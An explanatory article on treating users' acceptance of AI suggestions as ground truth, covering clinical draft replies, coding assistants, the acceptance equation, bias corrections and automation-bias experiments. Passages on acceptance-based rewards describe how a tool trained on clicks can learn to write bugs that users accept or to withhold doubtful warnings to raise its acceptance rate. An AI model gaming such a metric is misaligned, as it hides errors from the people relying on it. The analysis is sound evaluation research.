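# Operator acceptance as ground truth in evaluating AI assistants

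## What it means to treat acceptance as ground truth

AI assistants that draft text, suggest code or propose a diagnosis usually leave the final decision to a person, who accepts the suggestion or does something else. Software records that choice. Many organisations use the record to judge the assistant, and some use it to train the assistant further. They are then treating accepted suggestions as correct. Often they are correct, but people also accept wrong suggestions, and both look the same in the record.

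Suppose a patient messages a physician to ask what dose of a medicine to take now that the pharmacy has run out of the usual strength. An assistant inside the health record drafts a reply that is warm and well organised but gives twice the correct dose. The physician, at the end of a long clinic, skims the draft and sends it unchanged. The software logs one draft shown and one draft used, which the hospital's dashboard counts as a success. It will keep counting it as a success unless somebody connects the message with what later happens to the patient.

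The case is invented, but its parts are real, and researchers have since planted errors in drafted replies to see how many physicians would send them. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks while GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, drafted replies for them. Their main outcome was utilization, the share of replies with an available draft for which the clinician clicked "start with draft". It averaged 20%. They also measured time, usability and burnout, but not whether the replies were medically correct. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reported on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, which found that AI drafts often relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

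Physicians catch some of these errors. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft from a similar pilot in San Diego, written for a patient whose pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose in stock. The draft offered to prescribe that dose, while recommending an appointment to discuss it. The physician kept the pleasantries, dropped the offer and asked the patient about side effects, calling the dose "fairly high". The tired physician is probably not typical, since most drafts go unused. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low adoption across live pilots and a near-universal need for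 edits. But if the San Diego physician began the reply by clicking "start with draft", Stanford's definition would count that draft as used, and the log entry would be identical to the one for the tired physician, who sent a wrong dose.

### Terms

The *operator* is the person who receives an assistant's suggestion and decides whether to use it. Here the operator is a physician, but in other settings it is a pilot, a radiologist or a programmer. *Acceptance* is the recorded act of taking the suggestion, and the *acceptance rate* is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown.

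What counts as an acceptance depends on the software. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, counts a press of the Copy button as an acceptance but ignores the same copy made with Ctrl+C. A programmer who uses the button to copy a block of code and show a colleague what is wrong with it is therefore recorded as having accepted it. Rejections can also be accidental. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a write-up from an open-source training project, the editor logs a rejection whenever the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only looked away to answer a question.

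*Ground truth* is the answer treated as correct when scoring or training a system. For the patient's message, it should be the dose a careful prescriber would reach from the chart, but if acceptance serves as ground truth, it is whatever the physician sent. An *independent outcome* is a finding about what was correct that the assistant's suggestion did not influence, such as a biopsy, a test run or the verdict of a blinded expert panel. A junior pharmacist who works out the dose from the chart without seeing the draft supplies an independent outcome, but even a professor of medicine does not if they read the draft before agreeing with the dose.

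*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, described the two errors it can produce. In a *commission error*, the operator acts on a wrong suggestion "at the expense of verifying it against other available information". In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The physician who sends the wrong dose makes a commission error. If the patient had also mentioned chest pain, and the physician overlooked it because the draft left it out, that would be an omission error. Acceptance rates are especially poor at registering omissions, because an alerting tool that fails to flag a problem gives the operator no suggestion to accept or reject.

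The term "automation bias" is narrower than its everyday use. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that it applies only when the operator has access to evidence against the system's advice. A physician who accepts wrong advice with no chart to consult is not showing automation bias, though one with the chart open may be. The paper also distinguishes a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people see it and follow the system anyway. On its account, an error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias either. A wrong acceptance therefore does not by itself show that the operator trusted the machine too much.

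### Three uses of the same click

Organisations use acceptance as a product metric, as a label or reward in training, and as evidence that a human is checking the system. Each use rests on a different assumption about the operator.

As a product metric, acceptance stands for how good or how welcome the suggestions are. GitHub tells the companies that buy Copilot that a rising acceptance rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness", and advises them to consider surveys as well. An analytics vendor's documentation, *GitHub Copilot Metrics*, calls the rate "a direct measure of the quality and relevance" of the suggestions. GitHub's interpretation rests on the modest assumption that programmers tend to accept what helps them and leave what gets in their way. The vendor's depends on programmers recognising quality when they see it. Even on GitHub's interpretation, trust can rise without the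 assistant having earned it.

Training asks more of the operator. One version of it is pre-annotation, in which a model proposes labels for a large set of documents and people review and correct them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, note that the errors people let through pass into the data that train the next model. Another version uses the click directly as a reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its completion model by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards whatever earns it a higher score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified scheme: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and nothing when the model shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

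0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by showing a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance, and otherwise staying quiet. The reward that Cursor uses in practice also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things.

This formula has no term for correctness. Using it relies on the assumption that acceptance reflects correctness, which Jackson and colleagues make openly when they write that with a low accept rate "we're showing too many incorrect suggestions". For this to hold, operators must either judge each suggestion correctly or make random errors that largely cancel out over millions of clicks. Random errors would do limited harm, mostly by slowing the learning down. But if programmers regularly accept a certain kind of bug, training rewards the model for writing it. There is some reason to expect such systematic errors, because Beck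 and colleagues cite earlier annotation research in which errors were more systematic when people had started from a machine's proposals, and more random when they had worked alone.

The most demanding use treats acceptance as evidence of oversight. In the San Diego pilot, replies carried a default line telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. Tai-Seale and colleagues say the line was meant to provide transparency. But one of the drafts they printed already ended with that line before any physician had edited it. The patient in the invented case might well have received the wrong dose along with a statement that a doctor had reviewed and edited the message.

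An operator's acceptance counts as a check only if the operator looked, had the time and information to judge, and would have refused a bad suggestion. The last condition matters most, since a hospital wants a physician in the process chiefly for the occasions when the draft is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, concluded from cases in driving, aviation and missile defence that putting a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes how software meant to add a layer of defence against prescribing errors can instead replace the clinician's own efforts to find them.

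### Why organisations use it anyway

Acceptance is still a reasonable thing to collect. For patient replies, the alternative is to pay a second clinician to read the chart and judge the draft, which takes about as much attention as the assistant was meant to save. A click requires no extra work, and clicks arrive immediately and in enormous numbers. Cursor's completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training in one and a half to two hours. According to RLinf's write-up, using real clicks as the reward also means developers don't need to train a separate model to imitate human preferences.

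The clicks also come from real work, which is perhaps the best argument for them. A log contains the problems people actually had, rather than the ones somebody thought to include in a test set. Unlike an outside grader, the operator knows what they were trying to do. Jackson and colleagues observe that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes be unable to tell what the user will do next. An expert examining the same suggestion a week later might confirm that the code runs and still not know whether it was the code the programmer wanted.

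For matters of taste, the user's choice is close to what one wants to measure. When Tai-Seale and colleagues surveyed their physicians, some disliked the "overly nice" tone of the drafts, while one liked the empathy and felt better sending it. No outside test can settle that difference, and if a physician keeps a greeting, it suited that physician. But a physician accepts a draft's tone and its medical content with the same click, so a hospital could learn a lot from its log about which openings physicians like but very little about whether the doses are correct.

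Acceptance can be an unreliable measure even of taste, because people change their minds. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, defines a recommendation acceptance rate as the share of recommendations that users act on as given, by saving, sharing or touring a listing. It advises tracking this rate alongside buyers' ratings after a tour, and treats high acceptance followed by poor matches as a sign of overreliance. An early click measures how appealing the listing looked, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should buy the house.

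### Why people accept wrong suggestions

The concern about treating acceptance as ground truth has three main causes. Automation bias leads operators to rely on the system's output instead of evidence they could have checked. Operators may also accept a suggestion because they are tired or because correcting it would take more work. Finally, a wrong suggestion can be so plausible that even an operator who reads it with some care finds nothing to object to.

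The evidence that effort, fatigue and plausibility lead people to accept wrong outputs is uneven. Beck and colleagues tested effort in a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed emissions figures that a machine had extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong figures. On fatigue, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift, when they are handling several tasks at once and the system has generally been reliable. In a newer argument, about plausibility, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* holds that people put less effort into finding an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a similar worry about confident language plausible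 but says the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

The causes call for different remedies. A warning about overtrust will not help a physician with eighty messages left, and a lighter workload may do little to catch an error that looks right even to a rested reader. Operators can also reject good suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, in which people discount or override automated advice after seeing it fail, even where it outperforms them. Neither acceptance nor rejection proves whether a suggestion was good, and the acceptance rate depends on all of these factors as well as on how often the assistant is right.

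### Where the correct answer comes from

To count wrong acceptances, a researcher has to know which suggestions were wrong, and each way of knowing limits what the study can show.

Experimenters can plant the errors themselves. Skitka told student participants that an automated aid might mislead them but that their gauges were always accurate, so the right response was clear whenever the two disagreed. This makes errors easy to count, but the task is artificial and the gauges are more trustworthy than most real evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related caution about a mammography experiment in which radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The system was simulated, so the result concerns how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any tool in use performs. The experimenter also decides how often the advice is wrong, and operators may behave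 differently when errors are rare.

Records from products in use cover large amounts of real work, but they usually don't show whether the assistant's suggestions were correct. Researchers can check by following cases to an outcome, such as a software test or biopsy result, but these checks can miss errors. Software tests can miss faults that nobody wrote a test for. Biopsies go mainly to patients already suspected of having the disease, so a tumour that both the assistant and the radiologist missed may go undetected for years.

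Expert panels can judge almost anything, including the dose in a drafted reply, but experts disagree, and what they see first can sway them. Researchers often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality, but Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate quality when the same machine proposals have influenced all the reviewers. Five physicians who read the draft before the chart could agree on the wrong dose for the same reason that the physician who sent the reply missed the error.

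## What an acceptance rate can and cannot show

An assistant's acceptance rate depends on both its accuracy and its operators' habits. Ranking assistants by acceptance can therefore mislead, because the less accurate of two assistants can easily have the higher rate.

### The acceptance equation

Let *p* be the share of an assistant's suggestions that are correct. The *right-acceptance rate*, *a*, is the share of correct suggestions that operators accept, and the *wrong-acceptance rate*, *b*, is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. Correct accepted suggestions make up *p* × *a* of everything shown, and wrong accepted ones make up (1 − *p*) × *b*. The acceptance rate, *A*, is the sum:

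*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose two hospitals each try an AI assistant that drafts replies to patient messages, and each assistant drafts 1,000 replies. At the first hospital, 900 drafts are correct, and physicians accept 95% of the correct drafts and 50% of the wrong ones. The second hospital's assistant writes more smoothly, but only 800 of its drafts are correct. Physicians there accept 95% of the correct drafts and 90% of the wrong ones.

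| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are correct (*p*) | 90% | 80% |
| Right-acceptance rate (*a*) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate (*b*) | 50% | 90% |
| Correct drafts accepted | 855 | 760 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 50 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate (*A*) | 90.5% | 94% |
| Accepted drafts that are wrong | 5.5% | 19% |

A dashboard would rank the second assistant higher, although its patients receive more than three times as many wrong replies.

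The same figures show how much the physicians' review improves accuracy. The share of accepted drafts that are correct is *pa*/*A*, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value; *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for a diagnostic test. At the first hospital, review raises accuracy from 90% of the drafts shown to 94.5% of the drafts sent. At the second, it raises accuracy from 80% to just under 81%, a gain of less than one percentage point, even though a physician looks at every message.

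Low acceptance is no easier to interpret. The Stanford clinicians used about 20% of the drafts available to them, which could happen whether most of the drafts were correct or most were wrong. If they used 21% of the correct drafts and 2% of the wrong ones, about 95% of the drafts were correct. If they used half of the correct drafts and a tenth of the wrong ones, only a quarter were correct.

### From acceptance back to accuracy

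A log gives *A* but not *p*, *a* or *b*, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Each row below produces an acceptance rate of 94%.

| *p* | *a* | *b* | Accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 45% | 1% |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 48% |
| 20% | 94% | 94% | 80% |

In the last row, operators accept correct and wrong suggestions equally often, so any value of *p* would give the same acceptance rate. Collecting more clicks doesn't help distinguish the rows, since a million clicks with a 94% acceptance rate fit all four as well as a thousand do.

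An organisation that has measured *a* and *b* some other way, for instance with an audit sample, can rearrange the equation to recover accuracy:

*p* = (*A* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way, with the test's true positive rate in place of *a* and its false positive rate in place of *b*. Researchers have recently turned to it for a similar problem, in which one language model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a correction to the raw share of answers that the judge approves, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes it among the available estimators.

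The formula is exact, but a small error in *b* can change its estimate a lot. With the second hospital's true values, it gives the correct answer of 0.04/0.05, or 80%. If the hospital assumes that *b* is 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimate rises to 0.09/0.10, or 90%, and the worse assistant appears to match the better one. If it assumes 0.92, the estimate falls to 67%. At the first hospital, underestimating *b* by five points would raise the estimate only from 90% to 91%.

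The difference comes from the denominator, *a* − *b*. Physicians at the second hospital accept correct and wrong drafts at almost the same rate, so the denominator is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies both mistakes and chance variation. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the standard error with 1,000 drafts would be 15 percentage points at the second hospital and 2 points at the first, even if *a* and *b* were known exactly. The correction therefore works worst where operators are least able to tell correct drafts from wrong ones, which is also where the raw acceptance rate is most misleading.

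Even a good test can leave a lot of uncertainty if it was validated on few people. Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had caught 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study having only 32 uninfected people, since one more or one fewer false alarm would have changed the estimate considerably.

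Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which is a useful warning. A hospital that observes 94% acceptance and assumes *a* = 0.92 and *b* = 0.50 will calculate that 105% of its drafts are correct. No accuracy could produce 94% acceptance with those values, so at least one of them must be wrong. But an incorrect assumption that leads to a believable figure, such as the second hospital's 90%, gives no such warning.

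### Comparing two versions

Many companies don't need to know *p*. They want to know whether the new version of an assistant is better than the old one, and here acceptance can be a valid guide. If *a* and *b* are the same for both versions, the difference in acceptance is

*A*(new) − *A*(old) = (*a* − *b*) × (*p*(new) − *p*(old))

As long as operators accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, the more accurate version will have the higher acceptance rate, but the difference may be hard to detect. A five-point gain in accuracy would raise acceptance by 2.25 points with the first hospital's physicians and by 0.25 points with the second's.

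The condition is strict because correctness must be the only difference between the versions' suggestions that affects operators' responses. A company can make the users and tasks comparable by assigning versions at random, but this does not control for the wording of the suggestions, which is part of the version. Suppose the first hospital adopts a more fluent model that is correct 88% of the time instead of 90%, and its fluency raises *b* from 50% to 70%. Acceptance rises from 90.5% to 92%, so even a perfectly run randomised test would favour the less accurate model.

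Like fluency, the kinds of errors in the drafts can change *b*. Suppose half of the first hospital's 100 wrong drafts were so absurd that physicians always rejected them, and the other half were so subtle that physicians always accepted them. The developer then fixes all the absurd ones. Accuracy rises to 95% and acceptance to about 95%, so the comparison correctly shows an improvement. But physicians miss every remaining error, so *b* is now 100%, and patients receive exactly as many wrong replies as before. If the hospital put its old value of *b* into the Rogan–Gladen formula, it would estimate that slightly more than 100% of the drafts were now correct.

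*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a reversal of this kind in real data, though with language models as judges instead of people. Two judges marked answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but its raw approval rates from the two judges were 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen's, because both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. With one judge, the gap equivalent to *a* − *b* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

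Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's error rates did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner. Fiedler advises measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them. The same arithmetic applies to a physician reading drafts. Nothing suggests that physicians have the same biases as these judges, but there is no obvious reason to expect people's error rates to stay fixed when the style of the suggestions changes.

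### Acceptance as the reference standard

Medical researchers considered circular evaluation long before AI assistants existed. They evaluate a diagnostic test, called the index test, by comparing its results with a reference standard, the method used to determine who has the disease. *Incorporation bias* occurs when the index test's result is part of the reference standard. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that this bias makes the test look better than it is at identifying both sick and healthy people.

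Kohn and colleagues give the example of a blood test for acute heart failure. Two cardiologists decided from patients' charts who had the condition. They saw the chest X-rays but not the blood test results. The researchers then reported that, of the clinical findings, an enlarged heart on the X-ray best predicted heart failure. Kohn and colleagues say this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decisions. They make a similar objection to using the treating physician's final diagnosis as the reference standard, since the physician has probably used the test to reach it. Such a study measures how well the test predicts the doctor's conclusion.

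Using acceptance as ground truth is a rather extreme case of incorporation bias. The suggestion is the index test, and the reference standard is the operator's reaction to it. The cardiologists had the rest of the chart in front of them, whereas an operator may accept a suggestion without consulting anything else. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)*, a reporting guideline, asks researchers to state whether the people interpreting the reference standard could see the AI's output. When acceptance is the reference standard, they always can, because operators have to see a suggestion to accept it.

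Published evaluations of AI sometimes contain the same circularity. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study that tested commercial software against radiologists on 50 cat and dog cases. The study classed each finding as normal or abnormal by taking the median of the radiologists' and the software's assessments, so the software's output helped set the standard used to judge it.

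A reference standard can overstate software's accuracy if it relies on the same evidence as the software, even when the software's output plays no part in setting the standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image, or its source was unclear. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. Other differences between the evaluations may explain some of that gap, but neither the software nor a human reader can detect a small lesion that doesn't appear on the image.

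Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, note that if a test still looks poor despite incorporation bias, readers can believe the result. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a low acceptance rate, because operators leave good suggestions unused for many reasons, such as looking away for ten seconds.

A second bias appears when organisations do check correctness but choose what to check based on what operators accepted. *Partial verification bias* arises when people who test positive are more likely to receive the reference standard, and researchers analyse only those who received it. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in it had had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes it look useless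 as a sign. But surgeons rarely operate on a child who doesn't have the pain, so the study left out most of the children whose lack of pain had correctly ruled out appendicitis.

If the second hospital asks pharmacists to check a random sample of the drafts that physicians accepted, they will find that about 19% are wrong. This estimate is accurate and useful, and Newman and Kohn likewise note that partial verification need not distort the positive predictive value if the cases checked resemble the rest. But the pharmacists will learn nothing about the 60 drafts that physicians rejected (40 correct and 20 wrong), and the hospital cannot calculate *p*, *a* or *b* without those counts. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports a study of rheumatic heart disease that handled the equivalent problem by giving the confirmatory scan to every child who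 screened positive and to a random sample of those who screened negative.

### Problems the assistant never raised

An acceptance rate covers only the suggestions that the assistant made. The log does not record omission errors, where the assistant failed to flag a problem, and a tool can raise its acceptance rate by flagging fewer problems.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of which contain a serious error. It flags 60 prescriptions, 40 of them correctly, and physicians act on 38 of the correct warnings and 6 of the false alarms. The acceptance rate is 44 out of 60, or 73%. The developer then raises the tool's threshold for flagging, and it flags only the 20 clearest errors. Physicians act on 19 of these, so the acceptance rate rises to 95%, but the tool now misses 30 serious errors, up from 10.

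The acceptance equation still holds here. The tool's warnings are more accurate than before and *a* has stayed at 95%, but *p* describes only the warnings that physicians saw. Rewarding a tool for its acceptance rate favors withholding warnings in doubtful cases, and in prescribing those may be the cases where a second opinion would help most. Cursor's reward scheme deliberately favors withholding doubtful suggestions, which is sensible for code completion because a programmer who gets no suggestion simply keeps typing.

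Even a reviewer who checks drafted text for correctness can miss an omission. If they check only whether the statements are true, they would approve a reply that ignores the patient's chest pain.

### Agreement and influence

Acceptance is also weak evidence that the assistant changed anything. A programmer may accept a line they were about to type anyway, and a radiologist may accept a diagnosis they had already reached on their own. To measure influence, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the suggestion, which product logs seldom record.

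*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analyses four experiments involving more than 300 clinicians. Each clinician gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers calculated how often the final answer matched the AI's. They also calculated an influence index, which is agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus agreement before, with both figures adjusted for chance agreement.

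| Experiment | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Agreed answers that were wrong | Answers changed to match AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 80% | 81% | 11% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 79% | 27% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 72% | 4% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 71% | 9% | 3% | 0.00 |

Agreement was nearly the same for the MRI scans and the X-rays, but the advice had almost no influence on the MRI answers and a good deal on the X-ray answers. The odds of a correct answer doubled with AI advice in the X-ray experiment and rose by only 6% in the MRI one. The MRI result makes sense because the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own. If two readers are right 79% and 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 67% of cases, which is not much lower than the observed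 71%.

The ECG experiment had the second-highest agreement and by far the most shared mistakes. Its agreement and error figures imply that clinicians ended up agreeing with roughly 70% of the AI's wrong answers. The same calculation for the X-rays gives about 13%, if the AI's stated accuracy held for the images used. This rate, *b*, therefore differed more than fivefold between the two experiments, although their agreement rates were only seven percentage points apart. The difference doesn't show that ECG advice is more persuasive, because the tasks and clinicians differed, and the X-ray experiment had only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each. The ECG readers were also right only 56% of the time unaided, so some of them probably held the AI's wrong answer before they saw it. A high *b* can include both people the AI misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone.

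The influence index rises whenever people move towards the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Like the acceptance rate, it needs to be paired with an independent measure of the outcome.

### Rates with different denominators

Studies of wrong acceptance often report an "automation bias rate", but they don't all calculate the same thing. Campagner and colleagues list twelve existing measures of reliance on AI, several of which have different denominators, and then propose their own definition of automation bias as an odds ratio.

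A hypothetical experiment shows how much the results can differ. Radiologists read 1,000 scans, and the AI gives wrong advice on 200 of them. The radiologists' first answer is correct in 150 of those cases, but in 60 of these they switch to the AI's wrong answer. In the other 50 cases their first answer is wrong, and in 40 of these their final answer matches the AI's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
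|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions that people accepted | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Correct first answers that people abandoned for wrong advice | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| All decisions in which wrong advice replaced a correct answer | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Campagner and colleagues' odds ratio | (60/940) ÷ (90/910) | 0.65 |

A reader who met these figures in four different papers might think the first group of radiologists was eight times as gullible as the third. The odds ratio could also mislead, because Campagner and colleagues treat a value of 1 or below as no significant indication of automation bias. By that standard, a group that gave up 40% of its correct answers when the AI was wrong would show no significant sign of bias. They are not entirely consistent on this, since they also describe the ECG experiment's 0.30 as particularly high.

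Another problem with dividing by all decisions is that the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI made half as many mistakes and the radiologists behaved as before, the 6% would fall to 3%. If an experimenter planted errors in half the scans, the 6% would rise to 15%. The first two measures would stay the same in both cases, and only the first is the *b* in the acceptance equation.

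## Experiments with failing automation in cockpits and prescribing

Experimenters cannot measure the wrong-acceptance rate, *b*, from a product log, so they make some suggestions wrong on purpose. Aviation psychologists have done this for decades. They give operators a simulated task and an automated aid that usually works, make the aid fail at chosen moments, and count how many people notice. Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction. The share of wrong instructions that they follow is *b*.

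*Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes an early version of the method, a 1967 experiment by Miller and Elkind. People used a control to cancel out disturbances, and partway through, the experimenters changed how strongly the control responded or reversed its direction. Some people took far longer than others to notice. Researchers still use versions of this design. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid whose reliability fell by 0%, 5% or 10% without warning. It estimates how large the drop in reliability must be before half of them report a change.

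### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the experiments that established the approach for automated monitoring. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The system's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

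After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. Some people in the constant group had a system that was consistently poor, so high reliability alone doesn't seem to explain the result. A system whose reliability keeps changing may give people more reason to keep checking it. Most AI assistants in daily use are closer to the constant kind, at least between updates.

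When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. A physician answering messages between appointments is in much the same position.

### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things without automation, so measuring an automated aid's effect requires a comparison group that does the task without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as the first direct comparison of this kind. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

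Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and displayed how to respond. The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events. It was silent on six that needed a response, and on the other six it displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

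| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so all six events with wrong instructions count as correct for them in the totals. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

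The students followed wrong instructions without thinking especially highly of the aid. On average they guessed that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly with the belief that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints (0.66) than with how accurate they thought it was.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Aviation Today presented the experiment as cause for alarm about cockpit design and didn't mention this. The aid also introduced errors that the students would hardly ever have made alone, and an evaluation that reports only the improvement or only the errors will mislead its readers.

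### A false engine fire

Students playing a simulation for course credit may not behave like professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded that they had five other indicators of an engine fire.

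According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had the evidence in front of them but acted on the message anyway. The magazine also reports a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment.

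When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. An operator can sincerely report having looked at the evidence and be wrong, which matters for any organisation that treats a sign-off as proof of checking.

In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US aviation regulator, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) note that the more experienced professional pilots in the 1998 study showed more automation bias. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Riley, in which pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems that had failed. One explanation they offer is that experts recognise familiar patterns and act on them quickly. This works well for judging a landing through the window, but less well when pilots have to read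 and compare information from several electronic displays.

### What reduced the errors

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch failures that the first missed, using 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. Adding a second person may help little if each expects the other, or the machine, to be watching.

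The same experiment tested reminders and training. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. Telling students in training that they *must* verify each instruction, rather than that they could, made no significant difference either. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did better, following an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training.

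That is a reduction of about a third, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Training might work better for commission errors because a wrong instruction gives the operator a particular moment to check something, whereas avoiding omission errors means watching all the time.

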